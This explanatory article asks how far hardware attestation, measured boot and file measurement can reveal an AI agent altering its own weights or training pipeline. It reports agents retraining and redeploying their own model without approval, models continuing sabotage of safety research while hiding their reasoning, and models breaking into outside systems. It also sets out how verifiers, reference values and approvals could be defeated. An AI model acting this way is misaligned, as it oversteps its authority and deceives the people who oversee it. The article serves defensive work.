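# Can Hardware Attestation Detect an AI Agent Tampering With Its Own Weights or Training Pipeline?

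## Hashes, signatures and attestation reports: the basics

Hardware attestation lets a computer prove to an outside party which software and data it has loaded, using a cryptographic key built into one of its chips. A network operator can use it to keep compromised laptops off the network. A company that owns a machine-learning model can use it to check a customer's device before sending the model to it.

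A newer possible use of attestation is to detect unapproved changes made by AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts on a computer system through tools, with whatever permissions people have given it. An agent that does engineering work for an AI developer might have permissions on the machines that store its own weights or train its next version. Whether attestation could reveal an unapproved change there depends on a few pieces of cryptography and on exactly what the check compares.

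### Weights, checkpoints and training jobs

A model is stored on a computer as a set of files. These hold its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A large model has billions of weights, written to disk one after another. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. As with any other files, a program with permission to write to them can change them. To run the model, a server copies the weights from disk into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. This creates a second copy of the weights, and changing one copy does not change the other.

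A training job is a program that produces new weights. It starts from an existing set (random numbers, if the model is new), reads training data in batches, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, according to settings such as how large each adjustment may be. It periodically saves the current weights to disk so that the run can resume after a crash. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and each checkpoint legitimately differs from the one before. The training pipeline is the code, data, settings and machines that turn one set of weights into another. Tampering here means a change to the weights or pipeline that nobody entitled to approve it has knowingly approved.

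### Hashes

Computers can compare files too large to check by eye, such as 16 gigabytes of data, by comparing short fingerprints called hashes. A hash function computes a hash of fixed length from data of any practical size. The same data always gives the same hash, and anyone can repeat the calculation because it involves no secret. The US standards agency NIST defines one widely used hash function, SHA-256, in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one sentence or a whole model.

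Computer Science Wiki gives an example using SHA-224, a close relative with 224-bit hashes. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 730e109b. Adding a full stop at the end, which is one byte, produces a hash that begins 619cba8e. Of the 224 bits, 111 are different, about as many as if a coin toss had decided whether to flip each one. Changing a byte has the same effect as adding one. Under HAVAL, an older hash function, changing "dog" to "cog" changes the start of the hash from b89c551c to 60983bb8.

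A secure hash function is useful for security because nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. CS 161's *Cryptographic Hashes*, a chapter from a university computer security course, estimates that this would take about 2^128 operations for a 256-bit hash, far beyond any realistic amount of computing power. An agent that alters a weight file therefore cannot make the file keep its old SHA-256 hash. Some older functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, no longer give this protection.

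Different hashes show that two files differ, but not how. One flipped bit in one weight, an approved routine update, and a wholly different model all produce a hash that looks unrelated to the original. Whoever checks the hash also has to know which value to expect and have got it from a trusted source. In CS 161's example, the developers of the Ubuntu operating system can publish the correct hash over many channels, even in a newspaper, so that users can compare it with the hash of their downloaded copy. If an attacker can change the published hash as well as the software, the comparison won't reveal the tampering.

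### Digital signatures

A digital signature protects the expected hash, or any other data, against that kind of substitution. The signer uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the data, in practice usually from its hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that the data has not changed since.

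Both assurances fail if someone else obtains the private key, so NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) states that the security of the whole system depends on keeping that key secret. A signature also does not show whether the signer read the file, understood it, or should have signed it.

### One attestation exchange

A developer can sign a set of weights before shipping them. The signature shows which weights the developer shipped, but not what a particular server loaded afterwards. To show that, the server has to produce a report that its own software cannot fake.

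*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard description of how to do this. It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The evidence is a set of measurements, each of which is the hash of a component, such as the operating system, recorded where later software cannot erase it. Some machines measure components as they start up (measured boot), and some measure an enclave, which is a program or virtual machine that the processor shields from the rest of the server. A verifier then checks the measurements and decides what to do about them. *RFC 9334* splits that job between one party that checks and another that acts on the result, but it allows one machine to do both.

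The exchange then goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a random number that nobody could have predicted, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. A protected component in the machine combines the nonce with the recorded measurements and signs the lot. The signed list is the attestation report.
3. The verifier checks the signature, using certificates that lead back to the chip's manufacturer.
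4. It checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent, so that an old report will not pass.
5. It compares each measurement with a reference value, the approved hash for that component.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this on a small scale, using one workstation and a software emulator of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. One of the measurements represented the AI model. When nothing had been altered and the nonce was fresh, the verifier accepted the report. When Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature remained valid but the comparison failed, as it should. An old report sent in answer to a new nonce failed the freshness check. Sokolov had also included the hash of a record of the agent's actions in the report's signed data, and a forged record failed verification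 too.

This shows that the logic works, which few people doubted. The test used no real hardware, so it is not evidence of how real hardware holds up, and it used a made-up fingerprint in place of the hash of an actual weight file. Sokolov acknowledges both limits.

### What a fresh report leaves open

The nonce proves that the machine signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but not that the measurements inside are recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine may have computed the values long before signing them, for instance when it booted. A signed timestamp on each measurement would help, but many enclaves have no trusted clock of their own.

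Hashing a large model takes time, so designers prefer to do it once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the server hashes the weights at startup and reuses that hash for every later answer. Each report can therefore carry a new nonce but still rely on the hash from startup. This design is reasonable if nothing can change the weights after they are hashed, but the nonce doesn't show whether anything can.

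The machine's state may also change right after it signs a report. Requesting reports more often shortens the gap between them but cannot eliminate it.

### Why the signing key has to sit in hardware

Anyone who can use the signing key can produce a valid report with any measurements in it. If the key were in an ordinary file on the server, anyone with administrator rights could use it. An agent may have been given those rights, so the reports would not be reliable evidence of whether it had tampered with anything.

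So the part of the machine that signs has to be isolated from the part it reports on. Birkholz and colleagues describe ways to do this, from the weakest, where the operating system keeps programs apart, to the strongest, which uses specialised hardware built to withstand people opening the chip or interfering with its power supply. The weakest is no use against an agent with deep access to a server, because the agent might have changed the operating system. If the key never leaves the chip, administrator rights at least aren't enough to read it.

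Not everything sold as attestation has this property. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the signature comes from either dedicated hardware or a software imitation of a TPM, depending on the technology the customer picks. With the imitation, the customer also has to trust whatever runs that software.

Hardware attestation still requires trust in the manufacturer. A verifier accepts a measurement because it trusts the layer that took it, and it may trust that layer because a lower one measured it. The lowest layer, called the root of trust, is hardware or firmware with no layer beneath it to measure it. The verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurances about this layer, including that nobody copied the keys in the factory.

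### Six kinds of change

"Tampering with weights or training" covers quite different events, and attestation does much better on some than on others. Six test cases will serve to keep them apart:

- Changed system software: the firmware, operating system or model-serving program on a machine is not the approved version.
- Replaced weight files: the files on disk hold different weights from the approved ones.
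- Weights changed in memory: the files on disk are intact, but the copy that the processors are using differs from them.
- An altered training job: the code, data or settings of a run differ from what people approved.
- A harmful change that was approved: somebody with the authority to approve a change did so without grasping what it would do.
- Unwanted behaviour learned in an approved run: every file and setting was as intended, and the model that came out behaves in a way nobody wanted.

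### What a check needs in order to reveal tampering

For an attestation check to expose a change, five conditions have to hold together.

1. Something measured the part that changed. This sounds too obvious to mention, but it often fails for AI models. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its service for GPU reference values lists what GPU attestation covers: hardware configuration, firmware, initialisation and runtime states, driver microcode and some signed proprietary data. Model weights are not on the list. A GPU could pass every one of those checks while running any model at all. Measuring the model is extra engineering work, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do it.

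2. The part has not changed since the measurement. A server that hashes a weight file, then loads it, then runs it for a month has checked only the first of those moments. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes to narrow the gap by checking the model on the same GPU that will run it, inside one protected boundary.

3. The report is genuine and comes from the machine doing the work. A manufacturer's certificate shows that a real chip signed the report, and the manufacturer has made a great many real chips. An honest report from an untouched server would satisfy the signature check, the nonce and the reference values while the altered server carried on next to it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between a report and the particular system it describes. One option is for the verifier to keep a list of the keys of specific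 machines, instead of trusting everything a manufacturer has vouched for.

4. The reference value is right. It has to be the hash of the thing people meant to approve, and nobody else may be able to edit it. NVIDIA generates the values for its drivers and firmware when it builds them, signs them, and stores them outside its customers' systems. No chip maker can do that for a developer's weights. The developer has to supply the value, and supply a new one after each approved update.

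5. The verifier is out of the agent's reach. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* offers customers a choice between a remote service and a verifier that runs locally. NVIDIA says the remote one runs in an attested enclave of its own. A local verifier may be perfectly adequate against an outside attacker, but if an agent controls the machine it runs on, its verdict means little.

If any one of these fails, an altered system can still produce a match.

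### What a match proves

If all five hold and every hash matches, the verifier knows that this machine loaded the files somebody approved. This can be very strong evidence of the files' identity, but it doesn't show whether they are any good. In the last two test cases, the harmful change that somebody approved and the behaviour learned in an approved run, the hashes correctly match.

Vendors tend to blur the difference between showing that software is unmodified and showing that it does what it should. NVIDIA defines attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Matching measurements support "authentic" and "unmodified" for the parts the machine measured, but "operating as intended" requires someone to have worked out what the software does. People in AI governance also use the word "attestation" for something else. RAND's *Confidential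 Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which require testing the model. A hash can tie the test results to one exact set of weights, so that nobody can swap in another set unnoticed.

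## What it means for an agent to tamper with its own weights or training

Engineers change weights and training pipelines all the time, and they increasingly hand that work to agents. A legitimate change can consist of exactly the same steps as an illegitimate one, but it has the knowing approval of somebody entitled to give it.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use nearly the same criterion in *AI Integrity*. They define the integrity of an AI system as the absence of "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behaviour, and apply this definition to the weights, the training data, and the machines that train and run the model. This is slightly broader than a test of approval alone because it also covers changes that an authorized person makes in secret.

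### Changes that don't count as tampering

An agent is not tampering when it changes weights or training because the people in charge assigned it that work. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, and the model edited them and improved. They also had it repair a damaged copy of itself. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a neural network's training run. It reads the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the architecture while training continues.

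doubleAI's arrangement does strain the definition a little. People there approved a type of change without knowing which changes the agent would make. That still seems like knowing approval, provided the agent stays within whatever limits they set. It is awkward for attestation, though, because nobody can give a verifier the hash of training code that the agent has yet to write.

A change counts as tampering only if the agent's actions were aimed at altering the weights or the pipeline, even if they weren't aimed at causing harm. A failing disk can corrupt a weight file, and an agent can overwrite the wrong file by mistake. Nobody approved either change, but "accidental damage" is a better name for them because neither was an attempt to alter the model. An attestation check cannot distinguish accidental damage from tampering, so somebody has to investigate each mismatch.

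Two of Anthropic's risk reports on its Claude models treat mistakes differently. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of catastrophe. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the later Claude Mythos Preview excludes "honest mistakes", but still covers misaligned actions, those contrary to what the developer intended, even if the harm was only a side effect.

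Weight theft is also distinct from tampering. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original unchanged, so every hash on the original server still matches. Banerjee and Aarne classify theft as a problem of confidentiality, the protection of secrets, and argue that integrity has had much less attention. The same agent could both steal weights and tamper with them, but a system that is good at detecting changes to weights may be useless for detecting theft.

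### An agent told to fix an application

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment in which an agent replaced its own model without anyone telling it to. The system was built on a single open-weights model, one whose weights an organisation can download and run on its own servers. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint, so replacing it would change both.

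The application was meant to translate plain-language requests into commands in kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. A user might ask it to add "rating minus 1.09" to a table as a new column. The application scored 0% on a set of test queries at the start, so any improvement would be easy to see.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code and testing tools, the model's weights, training tools, and the means to deploy a new model. It could therefore fix the software around the model or change the model itself.

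The agent identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it (trained it further on selected examples) and deployed the new version. This replaced the model behind the application and all future instances of the agent.

Whether an agent did this depended strongly on how capable it was and on its surroundings. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. This seems to reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of willingness. If so, they will probably become more reliable as models improve.

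Irregular also demonstrated other effects of such an update. In one demonstration, the updated model absorbed sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the original source. In another, the agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model. A person who asked for better kelp translations could therefore get a model that leaks data in an unrelated product. The full effects of a round of training are hard to work out afterwards.

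By the test of knowing approval, the agent tampered, even though it was only doing the job it had. Irregular had asked it to fix the system and had supplied everything it needed to retrain the model, which arguably implied permission. But giving an agent the technical ability to do something isn't the same as agreeing that it should. Irregular similarly argues that although training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering, nobody separately authorised the lasting change they produce together.

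If the instruction had also allowed the agent to retrain and replace the model, the same actions would have been authorised maintenance rather than tampering. The files and their hashes could have been identical in both cases.

The experiment does not show an agent trying to evade anyone. The agent already had the weights and the deployment path, so it had no barrier to get around, and the change served its task. The experiment also made retraining unusually attractive, because the application could not handle the invented language at all. Many real faults have an easier fix in the surrounding software, and Irregular found that retraining was less likely when such a fix was obvious.

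Attestation could have detected this fairly easily on a server that measured its weights. But if the deployment path also registers a new reference value with each release, an agent that controls that path will get a match for whatever it releases.

### An agent that may train but not deploy

An organisation could let an agent train models but not deploy them. If the agent then trains a new model in its own workspace, using data and settings that people approved, it has not tampered with anything.

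If an agent runs a training job on different data from what people approved, it has tampered with the training pipeline, even if nobody ever uses the resulting model. A check on the production servers wouldn't reveal the change because they are still running the old weights, so detecting it requires a check on the training job.

Tampering is harder to identify when the agent hands over its model and a person deploys it. If the agent described the model accurately and the person misjudged it, the person made a bad decision, but the agent did not tamper. If the agent left out that it had changed the training data, that counts as tampering, because the person did not know what they were approving. The hashes are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart.

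It is therefore worth restricting more than permission to deploy. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify a model at all, and on how people evaluate and approve the modified model.

### Tests for sabotage of safety research

Irregular's agent had a mundane reason to change its model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for the more worrying case of models undermining research meant to make AI safe. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four Claude models, two of them pre-release versions. UK AISI placed each model in 297 simulated scenarios as a research agent inside an AI company. Some tasks involved adjusting the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models, and some of the research would have threatened the model's own continued operation.

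None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but staff reviewed them by hand and concluded that the grader was wrong.

The institute then tried a less natural test. It used a separate model to write realistic histories of an agent beginning to sabotage a project, cut each history off partway, and gave it to the tested model as its own work so far. The tested model could flag and correct the sabotage or continue it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

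Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, what it told the user differed from its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI is uncertain why.

The 7% comes from tests in which somebody else had already started the sabotage, so it doesn't estimate how often Mythos Preview would sabotage real work. UK AISI argues that the situation isn't wholly artificial, because a company that uses several models might have one take over a task from another. The unprompted test found no sabotage, but all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Anthropic has since released more capable models.

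Attestation would miss much of what the institute was looking for. An agent can spoil a safety experiment by designing it badly or misreporting the result, without changing any approved file. The sabotage affects the next model when people trust the experiment and act on it.

### How a model could affect its successors

Models now have many opportunities to affect their successors. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents and assess newly trained models. Anthropic says that in the worst case, Claude might deliberately put bugs into code or design flawed experiments.

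Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 lists eight pathways to catastrophe, and its report on Mythos Preview keeps six of them. Two of the six directly involve the training pipeline, "Code backdoors to help future misaligned models" and "Poisoning the training data of future models". In the other four, a model does deliberately poor work across safety research, undermines that research in targeted ways, copies itself out of the company, or runs inside the company without permission.

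None of the six is an agent editing its own weight file. That would be unusual in an agent's ordinary work, whereas writing code and data for the next model is a normal part of the job. This is a problem for attestation, because a replaced weight file is the easiest kind of change to catch. Poisoned data would show up as an altered training job if it were added without approval, but if a reviewer had accepted it along with everything else, it would be part of the approved job.

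Anthropic splits the risk into the chance that a model attempts one of these actions and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Attestation is mainly relevant to the second. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, and very low but higher than before for Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic is assessing its own models here, although a company has little to gain from making them look riskier.

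OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) responds with steps to strengthen model security and monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This behavior is closer to that of Irregular's over-helpful agent than to that of a model with a long-term plan.

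### The agent as an insider

Security teams already class people who do harm with access their organisation gave them as insider risks. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models belong in the same category. Their memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, is mainly about models in US government agencies, but the argument also applies to models on a developer's own servers.

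The memo uses the usual US definition of insider risk, in which someone with authorised access uses it to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". One of its human examples is Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had legitimate administrative access to the city's network and denied others control over parts of it. An agent with administrator rights on a training cluster has the same sort of power. Because the definition includes harm done carelessly or with good intentions, it also fits Irregular's agent.

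The category is useful because it discourages the common assumption that whoever holds valid credentials can be trusted. Much of computer security is about keeping outsiders from getting credentials, but an agent may have them from the moment it starts work.

An AI agent cannot open a server or attach a probe to a circuit board, so it needs a person to carry out any attack that requires physical access to the hardware. For tampering with weights, then, Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

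In other respects an agent could be worse than a human insider. It works quickly, and an organisation can run many copies at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of model activity for cases where Claude had got into outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so Anthropic had Claude review them. An earlier, narrower search had missed some relevant transcripts, including one of the four known incidents. Copies of one model also share the same weights, so they are likely to share the same faults, whereas a company's human administrators differ from one another.

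Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents and insiders as separate threats. That seems the better approach for choosing defences, because background checks on staff have no obvious equivalent for a model and most existing insider rules refer to "a person". Pistillo and colleagues themselves propose measures that suit models: adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and controls that hold even if the first two fail. They concede that models that misbehave in contrived tests won't necessarily do so in deployment. The argument for precautions doesn't depend on settling that, just as organisations restrict human administrators without first proving that any of them is dishonest.

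### Four levels of access

How far an agent could tamper depends on its permissions, and thinking about this is still at an early stage. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what AI security most needs. Frameworks for agents' permissions came third for importance, and research on how an AI system might attack its host infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that Irregular helped design the exercise and sells related services, so the rankings aren't entirely disinterested.

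Four levels of access matter most for attestation, and two of them involve virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run several. The host is everything underneath: the server's own operating system, its firmware, and the program that runs the virtual machines, called the hypervisor.

| Level of access | What the agent can change | Test cases within reach |
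|---|---|---|
| Inside a job | Files that its task can write to, such as training code, data and checkpoints | An altered training job; replaced weight files, if the task can write to them |
| Administrator of a virtual machine | Any software or files on that virtual machine, and the memory of programs running there | The same, plus changed system software and weights changed in memory |
| Control of the host | The host's own software, and any virtual machine without an enclave's protection | The same, across every unprotected virtual machine on the server |
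| A part in approvals | What counts as approved | A harmful change that was approved |

An agent inside a job is in the weakest position, but it can still do a lot if the job is training a model. doubleAI's agent, working inside a training run, could change nearly everything about what the network learned. However, an agent with only this access can't alter the operating system, so the operating system's measurements remain credible.

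That is no longer true once the agent administers the virtual machine, because it can change the software that hashes the weights or change the weights after the hash. Both the measurements and the signing key then have to be out of the agent's reach.

Whoever controlled the host used to control everything on the server. Enclaves are meant to change that, and an agent that controls the host is the hardest test of whether they work.

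An agent's role in approvals is separate from its level of system access. An agent could have no administrator rights on any system and still be the reviewer whose approval puts a change into production. If it can sign a release or edit a reference value, it doesn't need to defeat attestation. Irregular's agent had some of this power because it could put a new model into service without anyone else's approval.

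Real permissions tend to span more than one of these levels. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview cannot manage access controls, which should stop the model from simply granting itself more permissions. But Anthropic also says that the model has the opportunity to take most of the actions in its six pathways, and that limited permissions alone cannot rule out any of the pathways. Anthropic's safeguards include AI-assisted review of code changes, so models already help check what goes into the codebase, though they may not have the final say.

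The table omits the last of the six test cases, unwanted behaviour learned in an approved run, because it requires no access.

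## Measured boot: a record of the software a machine started

An agent with administrator rights can replace the operating system of the machine it works on. Any check that runs on the replacement is unreliable, because the replacement can fake the results. Measured boot avoids this problem by hashing the software earlier, while the machine starts up. Each piece of software hashes the next before running it, and a separate security component stores the hashes.

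### The Trusted Platform Module

In PCs and servers, that component is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can be a separate chip or part of the processor. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024), a paper on university computers, notes that TPMs are widespread in PCs, partly because Windows 11 requires one, but less common in servers. Some large operators build their own equivalent, such as Google's Titan chip. A developer that rents machines for AI work can't assume that those machines have a TPM or an equivalent.

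A TPM holds private keys that never leave it. According to *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, each TPM has a unique endorsement key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate showing that this key belongs to a genuine TPM. The TPM cannot sign attestation reports with the endorsement key, so it generates a separate attestation key to sign them. The verifier has to check that both keys belong to the same TPM, and it needs its own record of which TPM is in which machine.

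The TPM stores measurements in 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), numbered 0 to 23. As Lacko and Švenda explain in *TPMSpy* (2026), software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register by sending a measurement, which the TPM mixes into the existing value.

### Why a later component cannot erase an earlier entry

The TPM calculates the new value like this:

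new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. H's output always has the same length, so a register never fills up, however many measurements go into it.

Suppose that one register starts at zero and records the whole start-up. (Real machines spread the entries over several registers.)

1. The first code to run hashes the firmware, giving F. The register becomes R1 = H(0 ‖ F).
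2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system, giving B. The register becomes R2 = H(R1 ‖ B).
3. The boot loader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, giving K. The register becomes R3 = H(R2 ‖ K).

A verifier that knows the approved F, B and K can calculate R3 for itself and compare.

Suppose an agent replaces the kernel with an altered one whose hash is K′. The boot loader measures it before running it, so the register holds R3′ = H(R2 ‖ K′). Once running, the altered kernel can send the TPM anything, including the approved hash K, but sending K produces H(R3′ ‖ K), which is different from R3. To get back to R3, it would need to find an x for which H(R3′ ‖ x) equals R3, which would take around 2^256 guesses with SHA-256. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the boot loader then measures the altered kernel again.

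If the agent replaces the boot loader instead, the new one can report K no matter which kernel it loads. But the firmware has already recorded the new boot loader's hash, which doesn't match the expected one. An unaltered component always measures the first altered one, so the verifier can detect the mismatch and should distrust every entry after it.

This reasoning depends on the root of trust, the first code to run, recording accurate measurements. In the example deployment in *Attestation Security*, from the open-source attestation service Keylime, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard checks the firmware before loading it. Keylime's developers say the TPM can't verify that an entry is true and only stops anyone from rewriting it later.

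### Measured boot records, secure boot refuses

Many machines also use secure boot, a separate mechanism that checks the digital signature on each component and normally stops the machine from starting if a signature is invalid. Measured boot on its own lets an altered kernel run, and the evidence stays in the TPM until a verifier requests it.

Secure boot accepts anything with a valid signature, including old boot loaders with known security holes. Keylime's developers note that attackers have exploited this, and that fixing it is hard because revoking a signing key would stop many machines from booting. They recommend that the verifier compare the boot loader's hash with those of legitimate, up-to-date versions. Attestation would then fail if an agent swapped in a genuine but outdated boot loader, even though secure boot would accept it.

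An operator can also use measured boot to block access, through a feature called sealing. The security chip encrypts a secret and releases it only if the registers have the expected values. Google uses Titan to seal the credential that each production machine needs to communicate with the rest of the fleet. When Google updates a kernel, it issues a new credential that the machine can decrypt only after booting the new version, and revokes the old credential. A machine with the wrong kernel can still start, but it can't join its cluster or receive work.

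### The event log and the signed quote

A register holds a single hash, and the inputs can't be read back from it, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each measurement and what it was for. The TPM's attestation report, called a quote, covers the register values but not the log. The verifier checks the signature and nonce as usual, and compares the hashes in the log with its reference values. It then repeats the extend calculation for every log entry and checks that the results equal the register values in the quote.

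The log sits in ordinary memory, so an agent with enough access can edit it, but the recalculated values would then no longer match the quote. The *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the TPM, therefore treats the log as untrusted until it has been verified against the registers. The specification also lets the manufacturer publish a signed list of the expected firmware measurements, so the customer doesn't have to work them out.

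Lacko and Švenda tested how complete these logs are in practice. They placed a program between a virtual machine and a software TPM to capture every command that passed between them. They recorded 1,000 boots with each version from 245 to 258 of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems. The main log agreed with the captured commands, but some later measurements, including those of individual files, were in separate logs. A verifier that requested only the main log couldn't have accounted for the values in the registers that held those later measurements.

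Lacko and Švenda also found discrepancies between the software and its documentation. One systemd component had been measuring the kernel's start-up options since 2016, but nobody documented this until 2021. On a Fedora system, some documented measurements never appeared. None of this was tampering, but a verifier relying on the documentation could easily have raised an alarm.

Their method, like measured boot generally, cannot reveal software that no component measured. The log and the registers still agree in that case, so there is no sign that anything is missing.

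### What the boot record covers

The registers for firmware follow a common plan, which TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* sets out for a widely used open-source firmware. Those for the operating system vary more. On a Linux server the main ones are:

| Registers | What they record |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Firmware, drivers that load before the operating system, and their settings |
| 4–5 | The boot loader, its settings and the layout of the disk |
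| 7 | Secure boot settings, including which signers the machine accepts |
| 8–9 | With the common GRUB boot loader, its commands and the kernel's start-up options; with recent kernels, the first small set of files that the kernel loads |
| 10 | Individual files, if the operator turns on file measurement |

The boot loader also measures the kernel before starting it. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* describes how GRUB's record includes the individual commands in its configuration files. Recording these commands is useful because an agent could weaken a machine by starting the approved kernel with different options.

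The boot record doesn't include the model weights, the training script, the training data or the program that serves the model to users, because the machine loads them after it has started up. To cover these files, something has to hash them and extend a register with the result.

### Extending the record to files

The Linux kernel does this with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program first opens or runs a file, IMA checks the file against a list of rules. If a rule applies, IMA hashes the file's contents, adds the hash to its own log and extends a register, typically PCR 10. IMA can also refuse to open a file that lacks a valid signature. This signature check is the equivalent of secure boot for files, and it works without a TPM or a verifier.

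*Attestable Audit* (2026) gives an example in which a company runs a private script on a Linux server and proves the running script's hash by presenting IMA's log, the registers and a quote. The example isn't about training, but the same evidence would work for a training script, as long as IMA's rules cover it.

The Linux kernel documentation (2008) describes IMA as keeping hashes of programs and other sensitive system files, and an operator can write rules to measure more files or skip some. An operator who wants the weights in the record has to include them explicitly. The alternative is to measure everything, but Red Hat warns in *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* that measuring large numbers of files can slow a system significantly.

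IMA works much better for files that rarely change, such as a released model, than for training checkpoints. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, IMA logs a violation when one program has a file open for writing while another reads it, because the hash may then be wrong. A training job that keeps rewriting its own files could trigger many of these violations during normal operation.

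An entry in IMA's log shows only that the machine used a file with the recorded hash at some point since it booted. IMA doesn't detect later changes to the copy in memory, which is a serious gap for model weights.

Because IMA is part of the kernel, its log is only as reliable as the kernel. Keylime's *Threat Model* points out that checking a running system only makes sense if it booted correctly. The kernel must also have stayed intact since then. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a TPM and IMA to check applications, but it assumes the kernel is intact and treats attacks on the running kernel as out of scope. That may be reasonable for an agent confined to one job, but it is a big assumption for an agent with administrator rights, and the operator would have to lock down the kernel to justify it.

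### Checking a whole fleet

A quote is only useful if somebody checks it, and a training cluster may have thousands of machines. Keylime automates the checking. A small program on each machine collects the logs and quotes and sends them to a verifier on another machine, which repeats the checks at regular intervals. The small program doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it can't forge the TPM's signature. It could still send nothing, so the operator should treat a missing response as a failed check.

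IBM has used Keylime on its cloud servers. Peters and Almasi (2021) report that a server had to pass attestation before it could run any customer's work, and that IBM withdrew servers that failed later checks. At that stage IBM was checking only the boot record, but it planned to add file measurement later.

In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime used IMA's log to detect a policy violation in under a second, and cutting the server off from the others took about three seconds in total. This speed is valuable because an agent can do a lot in the minutes a person would need to read an alert. But these figures measure only how quickly the system responds to a mismatch, not how many mismatches come from real tampering.

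### Why updates cause false alarms

Administrators often change system software, and every change produces new hashes. In *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation*, Red Hat warns that any modification, including a kernel or system update, will make the machine fail attestation.

A verifier that sees an unfamiliar hash can't tell whether it came from an attacker or a security patch. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, identify this as a major obstacle to using the technology at all. Giving the verifier the new hashes before each update would solve the problem, but they explain that this is difficult because packages depend on one another, the final configuration can depend on the order of installation, and nobody knows when the next security patch will arrive.

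File measurement makes the problem much larger. *SLEUTH* (2018), a paper on a different kind of intrusion detector, followed four Ubuntu servers for three to five days. One upgrade changed 110 packages, and several thousand program and script files changed over the period. If IMA had been switched on, each changed file that a server later used could have produced a hash that was new to the verifier.

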